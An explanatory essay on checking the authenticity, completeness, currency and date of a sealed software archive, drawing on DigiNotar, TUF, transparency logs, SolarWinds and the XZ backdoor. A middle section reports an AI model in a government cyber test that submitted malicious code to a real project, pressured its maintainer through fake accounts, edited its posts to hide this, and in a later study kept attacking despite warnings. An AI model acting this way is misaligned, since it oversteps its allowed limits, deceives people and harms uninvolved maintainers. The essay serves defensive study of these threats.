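Reading the source takes the longest. A careful reviewer might manage 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the Scheme interpreter in GNU Mes, at about 5,000 lines, would take 25 hours to read. Modern GCC has millions of lines, and five million would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work. The people who open the archive can confirm within days or weeks that its programs match their source, but for most of that source they will have to rely on other people's reviews from before the archive was sealed.

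## Can a valid signature show who made the archive, what is missing and whether it is the latest?

A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular secret key to sign a particular root. People who rely on reviews from before the archive was sealed also need to know who the reviewers were, whether the makers left out anything important, and whether a later edition corrects their mistakes. They have to find these things out in other ways.

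### Who made the archive

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities sign certificates stating that a public key belongs to a particular website, and web browsers rely on them. The intruder got DigiNotar's systems to sign more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. That certificate had a valid signature, even though nobody at DigiNotar had approved it and the public key in it didn't belong to Google.

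Anyone can generate a key and label it with the names of the archive's makers, so people need separate evidence that the key belongs to those makers. Certificate authorities are a weak source of such evidence. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that browsers trust hundreds of authorities, directly or indirectly, and that any one of them can issue a false certificate for any site. Some programs instead remember the first key they see and warn the user if it changes. This protects regular users, but not new users or anyone on a freshly rebuilt machine, which has no remembered key.

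*Qubes Canary 048* (2026), published by the project behind the security-focused operating system Qubes OS, recommends a method that suits an archive better. It warns that a newly downloaded copy of the project's master key could be a forgery, and advises people to get the key's fingerprint from several independent sources, in different ways, and compare the results. An archive's makers can prepare for this by printing the public keys and the keyholders' names in the newspaper notice, in the library booklet and on cards. They can also invite guests to the signing ceremony from places that may one day need the archive. A guest who wrote down the keys there can confirm them years later without relying on a recording that an AI could have faked.

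People can know whose key signed the archive without knowing who wrote its contents. The makers sign the work of thousands of programmers, most of whom they have never met. They can include each project's own signatures and a record of where they got each file, but the same questions then apply to the projects' keys.

The keyholders may not have understood what they signed either. Each of them signs a 32-byte root calculated from a terabyte of data, which is too much for anyone to read. The signers at Bybit, the cryptocurrency exchange, approved a different transaction from the one shown on their screens. It would help if each keyholder signed a one-page statement that contains the root and describes what that person did. "I calculated this root from my own copy" claims much less than "I read the compiler's source code", so people could judge how far to rely on each signature, although a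 signed statement can still be false.

A valid signature can also result from a threat. Qubes OS tries to reveal threats with "canaries", signed statements that its security team publishes every few months. In the canary of 9 September 2026, the team states that nobody has ever served the project with a warrant, and that the next canary is due in the first fourteen days of December. If a canary doesn't appear, or a statement vanishes without a good explanation, users should be suspicious. Qubes OS admits that somebody could still use blackmail, or compromise the signers' laptops, to obtain a false canary.

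An archive's makers could publish canaries in the years after sealing. A long series would be mild evidence that nobody had pressured them. Once a crisis begins, a missing canary means little because the makers may have lost their internet connection.

### What is missing

The Linux distribution Debian keeps a public archive of all its past packages and takes a new snapshot about every six hours. In September 2019, a package arrived with a 134-character file name, too long for the archive's database. Imports failed until somebody changed the database a few days later, and Debian reports that the snapshots from 4 to 8 September are lost.

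The makers of an archive can sign a manifest, which lists the name and hash of every file. If someone later removes a compiler from a stored copy, the manifest will still list it. But if the compiler never reached the archive, the manifest won't list it, and the signature will be valid even though the compiler is missing.

People can still use the manifest to find out whether a file is absent. With a trustworthy computer, they can search the whole list. A suspect computer might report "not found" for a file that is there, perhaps so that an AI can offer its own version. To prevent this, the makers sort the manifest's entries alphabetically, build a separate Merkle tree over them and include its root in the signed statement.

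Suppose people want GCC 4.7.4, the last version of that compiler that they can build without a C++ compiler. If the archive has it, the suspect computer must supply its entry and Merkle path. If not, the computer must prove the absence:

1. It supplies the two entries on either side of the place where gcc-4.7.4 would be, such as gcc-4.6.4 and gcc-4.9.4, with a Merkle path for each.
2. People check both paths against the trusted root of the manifest.
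3. They work out each entry's position from its path. Starting at the root, they write 0 whenever the path goes left and 1 whenever it goes right. In a tree of eight entries, left-right-right gives 011, which is 3 in binary, and right-left-left gives 100, which is 4.
4. If the two positions are consecutive, no entry can lie between them, so the manifest doesn't list gcc-4.7.4.

For a manifest of a million files, each path has 20 hashes, so the proof is about 1.3 KB. The IBM 1401 could check it in about an hour. DNSSEC similarly proves that an internet name doesn't exist, using a signed record that gives the names on either side of where it would be.

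The proof works only if the whole list is sorted. An AI that had influenced the manifest could have put gcc-4.7.4 among the files beginning with "z", where the proof would miss it. Before sealing, several people should therefore check the order on their own computers, which takes one pass through the list. The proof also covers only the name, so the same compiler might be in the archive under a different name.

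Even a perfect proof that a file is missing doesn't show why. The makers may have had no licence to include it, rejected it because its build wasn't reproducible, or forgotten it. An AI that wanted certain Debian packages missing could have uploaded the file with the long name on purpose, and the gap would look the same as an accidental one.

The makers can help people notice suspicious gaps by publishing their selection rules and a list of everything they intend to include, well before sealing. If they then leave something out, they add an entry under its name explaining why, so a gap without an explanation deserves investigation. But the explanation may be untrue, and the list can't include things that nobody thought of. A trial rebuild would reveal a missing compiler, but probably not a missing manual on how to find malicious code in a hard drive.

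### Whether it is the latest

On Windows computers, Secure Boot allows only start-up programs with a trusted signature to run. WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) describes malware that got past this check on fully updated Windows 11 computers. The malware brought copies of older start-up files, which contained a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft had not yet added the old files to the list of revoked programs, so Secure Boot still accepted their signatures. This is a rollback, in which an attacker replaces the current version with an older, validly signed one.

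Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, examined ten package managers, the programs that install software on Linux and similar systems. Package managers download from mirrors, servers that hold copies of a project's files but not its signing key. The researchers used false credentials to get a mirror officially listed by all five Linux distributions they tried. A malicious mirror could exploit weaknesses in all ten package managers, and could supply several of them with old, correctly signed packages that had known flaws.

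The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of this research. Besides the root file described earlier, it has three kinds of signed file. A targets file lists the hashes of the programs, a snapshot file lists the version number of every targets file, and a timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. Each file has its own version number and expiry date. The table shows how TUF uses them and what happens on a newly rebuilt machine.

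| Attack | What the attacker does | TUF's defence | On a fresh machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Supplies files older than ones the machine has already accepted | Rejects any version number lower than the last one accepted | There is no earlier version to compare |
| Freeze | Keeps supplying the same outdated files | Rejects files that have passed their expiry date | The clock may be wrong, and every date has passed |
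| Mix-and-match | Combines files from different times | Accepts only the combination in the signed snapshot | Still works within one edition |

Under TUF's specification, a program compares a new version number with the trusted one, "if any", but a fresh machine has none. Cappos and colleagues found that most package managers wouldn't replace an installed package with an older version, so supplying an old version worked only when somebody installed a package for the first time. On a machine rebuilt from an archive, every package is installed for the first time. *Mercury* (2017) describes a later defence that compares the complete list of version numbers with the previous list, so it also needs earlier data to compare against.

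Expiry dates can't show whether an archive is the latest if people open it ten years after its makers sealed it. By then, all the dates will have passed in a genuine, up-to-date archive as well as in an outdated one, and TUF would stop and report a possible freeze attack in both cases. A hostile AI could also set a machine's clock back so that old files appeared current, but people know roughly what year it is and can correct the clock by hand.

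Users of Debian's archive already have this problem. Its package lists have expiry dates, so Debian tells people to turn off the date check before they use a snapshot more than about a dozen days old. Expired signing keys are harder to work around. In *apt ignoring check-valid-until flag* (2020), pabs lists workarounds, including running the package manager with a false clock and changing the signature checker's output from "expired" to "good". Another user had suggested an option that turns out to disable signature checks completely, a mistake that a tired recovery team could easily make too.

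By contrast, the Secure Boot specification expects computers to ignore certificate expiry dates, according to Debian (2026). Secure Boot's original certificates began to expire in June 2026, but Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that computers without the new ones will still start. The expiry dates therefore provide no protection against old, flawed files such as those BlackLotus used.

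An archive's makers should follow Secure Boot and leave out expiry dates that a program enforces. They can print the date when they plan to issue the next edition, so that people know whether to look for one. They can also print the edition number on each paper notice, because a fresh machine has no record of which editions have been issued. Anyone who finds the notice for edition 7 will then know that edition 6 isn't the latest.

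Finding no later notice doesn't prove that there is no later edition, because nothing the makers sealed in 2027 can show whether they issued another in 2031. An AI could exploit this by inventing an edition 9, so that people discard a genuine edition 7 and wait for it. TUF's developers call a similar trick a "fast-forward attack", in which someone raises the version numbers so far that programs reject the genuine updates that follow. An archive with a single edition avoids these problems, provided the makers print beside the public key that there will never be another.

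People using the archive need to know which edition they have more than they need the newest, because an older edition may be better. TUF blocks a return to older versions, which makes sense for an ordinary computer because software updates fix known flaws. But if a hostile AI appeared in 2029, people might prefer the 2027 edition to the 2030 one, and accept some old flaws on machines that they kept off the network.

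### Whether everyone has the same archive

Flame's makers gave their false Windows update only to the computers they were targeting, while everyone else got Microsoft's genuine updates. This probably helped Flame stay hidden for about two years. Someone with an archive's signing keys could do the same by signing two different versions of edition 7 and sending one of them only to a particular country. This is called equivocation, and a person who sees only one version can't detect it from the signature.

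Transparency logs make it harder to hide a second version of an archive. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes such logs for website certificates. Anyone can inspect the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested. The makers of an archive could likewise log each edition's root and tell people to reject any edition that isn't in the log. A thief who stole their keys would then have to log the forged edition's root, where the makers could see it.

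A log is a Merkle tree to which the operator can only add entries. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the tree's root. A Merkle path shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that the operator hasn't changed any earlier entries. Suppose someone has saved the root of a log with four entries, and the operator adds E and F. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the hash of the E–F pair. The operator sends the E–F hash, and the person joins it to the saved root, hashes the result and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the values wouldn't match. Logs of other sizes may need more hashes, but about twenty are enough for a log of a million entries.

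A dishonest operator can still keep two internally consistent logs and show the false one only to the victim. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) notes that the false log could hide an update by leaving out an entry, which would make a rollback easier. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that people can't detect the false log unless they learn from someone other than the operator which checkpoints others have seen.

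An independent witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a service whose users accept a checkpoint if two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of these witnesses share at least one member, so the operator can't get two conflicting checkpoints accepted unless at least one witness cheats or loses its key. If users accepted three signatures out of ten, two groups of three might share no member. The log's monitors would then need signatures from at least eight witnesses to guarantee an overlap with any three a user relied on, because 3 + 8 is more than 10.

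Using many witnesses is practical. Syta and colleagues built a system in which more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds, with a combined signature of about 100 bytes. An archive needs far fewer witnesses. If twenty each added a separate LMS signature, the signatures would total about 26 KB.

Witnesses don't check whether a log's contents are true or safe. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of firmware, where a witness couldn't tell whether the logged version was legitimate. Somebody who knows what the log should contain has to keep watching it. The makers can do this while they are alive and have a working computer, but not after an AI has taken over their network.

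Most of this can also work on paper. If the makers plan at most 32 editions, the complete log fits on one page, and they can reprint every earlier line each time they add one. People can then lay the new page beside an old one to see whether the earlier lines match, so they don't need a consistency proof. Librarians or notaries can act as witnesses by comparing each new page with the one in their files before stamping it. Before installing anything, recovery teams in different places can read their pages to one another by telephone or radio.

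If two pages list different roots for edition 7 and both have valid signatures from the makers' keys, someone with access to those keys signed both, but the signatures don't show which version is genuine. A team that has only one page and can't contact anyone else won't discover the conflict, and may not know which keys really belong to the makers.

### When someone made it

The signer, or the signer's computer, sets the date on a signature, so it can be false. In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on new SHA-1 certificates. Syta and colleagues point out that someone who steals a timestamping service's key can also sign false dates. To date an archive without trusting its signers, people need evidence for both the earliest and latest times someone could have sealed it.

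A root printed in an old newspaper shows the latest date the archive could have been made. To establish the earliest date, the makers can include something that nobody could have known in advance. Each Qubes canary does this. The September 2026 canary contains fifteen headlines from *Der Spiegel*, the *New York Times* and the BBC, and the hash of a recent Bitcoin block, so nobody could have written it months earlier.

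NIST also runs a randomness beacon, which publishes signed random numbers for uses like this, but an AI that had compromised the beacon might know the numbers in advance. A newspaper's front page is safer, particularly if it has a table of share prices. An attacker with an independent 1 in 100 chance of guessing each price would have a 1 in 10^40 chance of guessing twenty. People can also check the page against a paper copy in a library, whereas checking a beacon number requires a trustworthy record of the beacon.

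Suppose the makers add the front page from 1 March 2027 as the archive's last file, calculate the root, and print the root in the same newspaper on 15 March. Someone with both issues can confirm that the makers sealed the archive within those two weeks. The front page doesn't show that any other file is equally recent, since the makers could have written the rest years earlier.

Suppose an AI takes over in 2031, steals the signing keys, and makes a false archive labelled "March 2027". Old news is public, so the AI can include the front page from 1 March and pass the test for the earliest date. But the archive's root isn't in the issue of 15 March, and the AI would have to replace the surviving paper copies to put it there. The archive therefore fails the test for the latest date, even though its signature is valid. *Timestamp canaries* (2018), a post to the Qubes developers' mailing list,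 pointed out that headlines alone don't prevent canaries from being backdated, and suggested recording the canaries' hashes in a blockchain.

The front page helps against a thief who has the keys only briefly. In 2027, such a thief could sign false editions for 2028, 2029 and 2030, then release them one at a time after the makers had destroyed the keys. But those editions couldn't contain front pages from the years on their labels.

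| Archive | Contains the right front page | Root in a newspaper from the right date |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sealed in March 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Forged in 2031, labelled March 2027 | Yes, copied from an old newspaper | No |
| Signed with stolen keys in 2027, labelled March 2029 | No | Yes, if the forger buys a notice in 2029 |
| Forged in March 2027, labelled March 2027 | Yes | Yes, if the forger buys a notice that month |

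An AI might explain a missing notice by claiming the makers kept the root secret for security. People should not accept this, because secrecy does not protect a root. Unless its root appears in print or another independent record from 2027, an archive labelled 2027 could have been sealed the day they opened it.

The two tests can't detect the forgery in the last row, because its date is true. People can reject it only if they know which notice and public keys belong to the real makers.

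## Could the archive have been compromised before it was sealed?

Hashes, signatures and dated newspapers are used to check that an archive hasn't changed since it was sealed. If a file was already malicious by then, these checks help preserve it. An archive sealed in mid-March 2024 with the newest version of every program would have contained a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A matching root today would show only that the archive, including the back door, was unchanged.

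### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to manage their networks. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that seem to have been a test of whether the intruders could insert code. On 20 February 2020, they began adding a back door.

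They did this with a program that checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains what happened when the tool started to build Orion:

1. The program compared the hash of one source file with the value it expected, because replacing the wrong version might have broken the build and alerted the developers.
2. It saved a copy of that file and put a version containing the back door in its place. The new version switched off compiler warnings around the added lines.
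3. When the build finished, it restored the original file and deleted the copy.

Developers who read the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds then signed the finished program and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version.

Before the back door was discovered, SolarWinds investigated two support cases that it now believes may have been related to the attack. It didn't find the cause in either, even though two outside security companies helped with the first. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a hack of its own systems. SolarWinds learned of it on 12 December, nearly ten months after the intruders began adding it and about six months after they had removed it from the build system.

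According to SolarWinds, the intruders added the back door only during builds, so a rebuild on a clean computer would have exposed the attack. But customers didn't have the source code, and without a reproducible build, SolarWinds couldn't have been sure that a difference between the rebuilt and released versions came from tampering. An archive's makers can avoid this problem by refusing any program that they can't rebuild on computers outside its supplier's control.

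### The XZ back door

Rebuilding helps less when the malicious code arrives with the source. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to XZ Utils, which one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained. The next patch fixed a problem with reproducible builds. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes what followed. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Kumar and Ens were probably invented to pressure Collin, since their email addresses appeared almost nowhere else. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

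The attack had two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added compressed test files with machine code hidden in them. Decompression programs are tested on damaged and unusual files, so nobody expected these to be readable. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a package that included an altered build script, which wasn't in the project's public repository. During a build, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to XZ's library.

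On Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux, the remote login program SSH loads that library indirectly. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door because it slowed logins. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors had also given odd warnings. Jia Tan had spent nearly 28 months preparing the back door. Freund alerted Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release, when the back door had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

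If several people had rebuilt the Debian package from Jia Tan's release, they would all have produced the same back door, and their hashes would have matched. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes building XZ twice, once from the release package and once from the public repository, and comparing the finished programs. Comparing the source files instead causes too many false alarms, because developers often have good reasons to add generated files to a release.

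Malka's test could have caught this attack, but only if it built a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit x86 Linux, because the script added the back door only in those builds. If Jia Tan had risked putting the script in the public repository as well, both of the builds that the test compares would have contained the back door, and the test would have found nothing.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) recommends isolating the stages of a build so that the compiling stage can't read test files. This would have kept the back door out of the library. An archive's makers can get much the same effect by deleting test files before compiling, although an attacker who expected this would hide the code somewhere else.

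### An AI that put pressure on a maintainer

In July 2026, an AI model tried something similar during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had asked several models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models had open access to the internet and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the models not to use the internet against real people or deceive them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding the intended limits.

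AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. In its October account, AISI (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

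Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, so the incident is weak evidence of how a hostile AI would plant a lasting back door, but better evidence of ability. All the unsanctioned behaviour took place within four days, whereas Jia Tan's supporters kept up their complaints for months. Earning the maintainer's trust made Jia Tan so hard to detect. Mythos 5 didn't spend time doing this, but nothing suggests that a patient AI couldn't.

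Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 trials. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this was partly because it more often suspected a test.

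A model working on an unrelated task might plant code, just as a hostile AI might, and the code might never be removed. Anyone who seals an archive from now on has to allow for contributors who are AI models using invented names.

### Planted flaws and honest mistakes

Most of the security flaws in an archive will be honest mistakes. In 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. A programmer had forgotten to check the length of a message, a reviewer had missed it, and the flaw had been in released versions for two years. Some people suspected sabotage, which the programmer denied. Nobody could tell from the code alone, because a deliberate flaw could have looked exactly the same.

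The makers can reduce the risk of planted flaws by choosing contributors carefully or by sealing the archive before a particular attacker exists. Neither precaution removes accidental flaws, which can be open to more attackers than a planted one. The XZ back door worked only for someone with the attacker's key, while anyone who finds an accidental flaw may be able to exploit it.

AI models have become very good at finding such flaws. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. Any copy of OpenBSD sealed between 2000 and 2025 would have contained it.

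A hostile AI could attack machines rebuilt from an archive even if the archive is authentic and unchanged. It could study public copies of the archived programs, keep a list of their flaws, and use those flaws to break into a rebuilt machine as soon as somebody connected it to a network.

Before sealing the archive, the makers can use AI models to look for flaws, then include the fixes. This is worth doing, but it can't show that no flaws remain, and a more capable AI may find ones that the makers' models missed. The makers would also be relying on those models to report everything they found.

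### Choosing when to seal

An AI can't plant anything in an archive sealed before the AI existed, which is a good reason to seal early. GitHub took its Arctic snapshot in February 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and more than a year and a half before Jia Tan's first patch. The snapshot is very unlikely to contain code that an AI planted.

But that snapshot almost certainly contains Log4j, a program that records events on servers. A flaw introduced in 2013 let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j to record one short line of text, and its developers didn't learn of the flaw until late 2021. Someone attacking a machine rebuilt from the snapshot wouldn't have to discover the flaw, because instructions for exploiting it have been public for years.

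Old software may also fail to run on new computers. A Linux kernel from early 2020 does not support the Macs with Apple's own processors, which went on sale that November. The archive's makers can store suitable computers with it, though their parts will eventually fail. Older machines also have advantages for checking hashes.

The snapshot also predates NIST's post-quantum standards, so machines rebuilt from it would mostly protect their connections with RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

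The table compares three imaginary archives, each containing the newest public versions of these programs on the day its makers sealed it.

| Sealed | XZ back door | Log4j flaw | Post-quantum standards | Code planted by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | No | Yes | No | Very unlikely |
| Mid-March 2024 | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| December 2026 | No | No | Yes | Possible |

The makers can choose different dates for different software. Known flaws matter much less in a compiler that runs on an isolated computer and reads only source code that people have chosen. An archive could therefore include compilers and basic tools from before 2020, for offline use, and recent source code for operating systems, drivers and cryptography. People would compile the new code with the old tools, going through intermediate versions where necessary. The old compilers could also serve as the independent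 compilers in Wheeler's test for hidden implants. The recent code would still need a thorough review.

For the recent code, the makers could accept only versions that have been public for at least a year. This rule would have kept out the XZ back door, which went undetected for 33 days, and the SolarWinds one, which went undetected for nearly ten months. It would also leave out a year of security fixes. The makers could add important fixes separately, but somebody would have to check the new code in each one.

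A year is not a safe limit either, because these are two attacks that people discovered, and nobody knows how long undiscovered ones have lasted. Waiting helps only if other people use and examine the new versions in the meantime, and an attacker could design a back door that did nothing for the first few years.

### Comparing archives from different dates

Several organisations could seal archives independently, a few years apart, so that people could compare them. Comparison is most useful when two archives contain the same version of a program, because the copies should be identical. In 2011, attackers replaced the official package of vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, with one that gave complete control of a server to anyone who used ":)" as a username. Anyone with an earlier copy of the same version could have seen that the package had changed.

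The same comparison would have helped after the XZ attack. When someone on the same mailing list asked whether to switch to a release before 5.6.0, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker evidently had access to the signing key and could have altered older packages too. Those altered packages would have carried valid signatures, but an archive from 2021 would have contained original copies of the versions published before Jia Tan arrived.

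A match between archives is less informative than a mismatch, because their makers probably got the program from the same place. Three organisations that sealed the newest version of XZ in mid-March 2024 would all have had the same back door.

Archives from different dates will mostly contain different versions of software, and comparing them produces a long list of changes. The Linux kernel receives roughly 70,000 changes a year, nearly all harmless. Even a short list can be hard to interpret. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan added a typo, apparently on purpose, to a program that checks whether a computer supports a security feature called Landlock. The check then always failed, so XZ never used the feature. Comparing the new version with the previous one would have revealed the typo, but someone would still have had to recognise its effect. A difference between two archives may be a back door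 in the newer copy or a fix for a flaw in the older one.

Software can help sort the changes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a tool called Lily that compares an old and a new release of the same program. Lily runs the new release on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new release and that the same input doesn't cause in the old one.

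In tests on 50 clean releases and 50 with back doors, Lily detected an average of 83% of the back doors and gave false alarms for 4.3% of the clean releases. For an archive of 2,000 programs, that would mean about 86 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. But if an AI had planted three back doors, and Lily had an independent 83% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three would be 57%. Lily also can't detect a back door that is already in the older release, so Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a separate, more extensive check of the first version.

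Language models can also judge whether changes are malicious. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini (2025) summarised the differences between compiled copies of XZ 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judged the changes from the summaries. GPT-5 correctly identified the changes as malicious from either model's summary. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summary, but judged the changes harmless from its own. The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it is, because both models' training data may have included accounts of the XZ attack. This check is also better done by the archive's makers, who can try several models before sealing, because a recovery team might have no model it could trust.

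### Review, small programs and proofs

The makers can't read everything, so they have to choose programs small enough to read. They also have to read more than the source code. The back door in XZ, for example, was in test files and a build script. Before sealing the archive, the makers should remove every file that people can't read, or recreate it from files they can read.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of software in which several people must review each component and automated systems monitor contributors' behaviour. It argues that this would have prevented the XZ attack, since no single maintainer could have approved a release. That is plausible, but the proposal hasn't been tested in practice against an attacker. One attacker could also control several reviewers' accounts. Jia Tan probably had fake supporters, and Mythos 5 certainly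 did, so an archive's makers should meet their reviewers in person.

More reviewers help, but they may share a weakness, as the keyholders' devices may. If an AI designed a flaw to look innocent, all the reviewers would probably miss it for the same reason.

A formal proof can rule out a flaw without anyone having to notice it. In 2009, developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification describes. This rules out errors such as Heartbleed's missing length check in that code, whether somebody made them by accident or on purpose. The work took about twenty person-years, including the tools. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, which one person could read in about 44 hours at the speed assumed earlier, while Linux has tens of millions of lines.

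seL4 is only a kernel, so people would still need drivers, file systems and other programs, most of which have no such proof. The kernel can limit the damage by preventing a faulty program from interfering with the others, but it can't make a malicious compiler produce honest code.

As with the hash programs, a proof about source code doesn't cover the finished program. The XZ script added precompiled machine code during the build, so even a perfect proof about XZ's C files would not have covered it.

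The makers also have to check the specification. If it only requires a login program to accept the correct password, a program that also accepts a second, secret password still satisfies it. The specification has to say that the program accepts no other password. For a kernel or a hash checker, a few people can read the whole specification and argue about what is missing. Nobody has a complete specification for a web browser or a modern desktop. The makers should mark such programs as unproved in the manifest, and the people who open the archive should keep them off the first machines they rebuild.

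## What should people do when copies, seals and hashes disagree?

If a recovery team calculates the root of its archive and the result doesn't match the printed root, then the data, the printed root or the calculation must be wrong. The mismatch doesn't show which one, or whether anybody caused it on purpose.

The team can still use the undamaged parts of an archive while it looks for the cause of a mismatch. If one bit has flipped in a photograph, the recomputed root will be completely different from the printed root, but every undamaged chunk will still have a valid Merkle path to the printed root.

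### Finding the cause

The team should first make the storage device read-only, because some repair tools write to the device they are repairing. It can then work through four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the printed root with other paper copies, choosing their locations with dice.
2. Calculate the root again on a different kind of machine, using a different reader for the storage. If the two machines disagree about the same data, follow the difference down the tree and check the disputed step by hand. The team shouldn't simply believe whichever machine displays the printed root.
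3. If both machines get the same wrong root, use a stored copy of the tree, from any replica, to find the failing chunks.
4. Get the same chunks from replicas kept elsewhere and check them against the printed root.

| Finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The printed and calculated roots differ in one or two digits | Misprint or reading mistake |
| Other paper copies match the calculated root | Forged page, or a page for another edition |
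| A second machine gets the printed root, and a hand check supports it | Faulty or compromised checker |
| A few chunks fail, and the storage reader reports errors there | Decay |
| A few chunks fail, all in one program, and the reader reports no errors | Tampering with this copy |
| Nearly every chunk fails, but replicas elsewhere pass | Wrong settings, wrong edition or wholesale replacement of this copy |
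| Every replica has the same wrong root | Wrong root on paper, or replacement of every replica |

When nearly every chunk fails, the team should look for a simple mistake before it suspects a replacement. One wrong digit in the random number that goes in front of each chunk would make them all fail. An extra byte near the start of the data would shift everything after it, so all the later chunks would fail even though their contents had survived. The makers can print the correct hash of a short test chunk beside the root so people can check their settings first.

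### How error-correcting codes repair decay

Storage devices correct most decay themselves, using spare data. Many use Reed–Solomon codes, which rely on the same kind of arithmetic as Shamir's shares. To protect the numbers 3 and 5, a device could treat them as two points on a straight line and also store the next two points, giving 3, 5, 7, 9. If any two of the four become unreadable, the other two still determine the line. If one number changes but remains readable, the other three lie on a line that misses it, so the device can find and correct the error. Real codes use curves with many more points. LTO, a common type of archive tape, applies Reed–Solomon codes in two dimensions, as Göker explains in *Tape Roadmap & Challenges with using New High-Density Tapes*.

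These codes don't authenticate anything, because they use no secret. The numbers 4, 6, 8, 10 also lie on a line, so a device would accept them as undamaged. A drive calculates the spare numbers for whatever anyone saves on it, so an attacker doesn't have to.

A code can also make a wrong repair. Suppose the 7 and the 9 have changed to 9 and 12, so the device reads 3, 5, 9, 12. The 3, 9 and 12 lie on a line, so the device changes the genuine 5 to a 6. People should therefore hash every repaired chunk again and follow its path to the root.

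Hashes also let the codes repair more damage, because a failed hash shows which chunk is bad. In the example, the code can restore two numbers that are known to be bad, but only one if the device has to work out which is wrong. If the makers add ten spare chunks to every hundred, people can restore any ten bad chunks in each group with hashes, but only five without them.

Published error rates give some idea of how much decay to expect. LTO Program's *The benefits of LTO Ultrium tape technology* gives tape a life of up to 30 years and an error rate of 1 in 10^19. If that means one uncorrectable error per 10^19 bits, a full reading of the example archive has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an error. Makers of hard drives typically quote one unreadable sector per 10^14 or 10^15 bits, which makes the chance about 8% or 1% respectively. These are manufacturers' figures for equipment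 in good order, so they are of little use for predicting errors on a drive that has spent twenty years on a shelf.

In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) describe a system that libraries use to preserve electronic journals on cheap, ordinary computers. In more than 200 machine-years of testing, they found only one computer on which undetected errors had affected the comparison of copies. Most of the errors they saw came from the write-once CDs that held the system's software, so a recovery team that installs software from write-once discs should make several copies of each disc.

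### Telling decay from tampering

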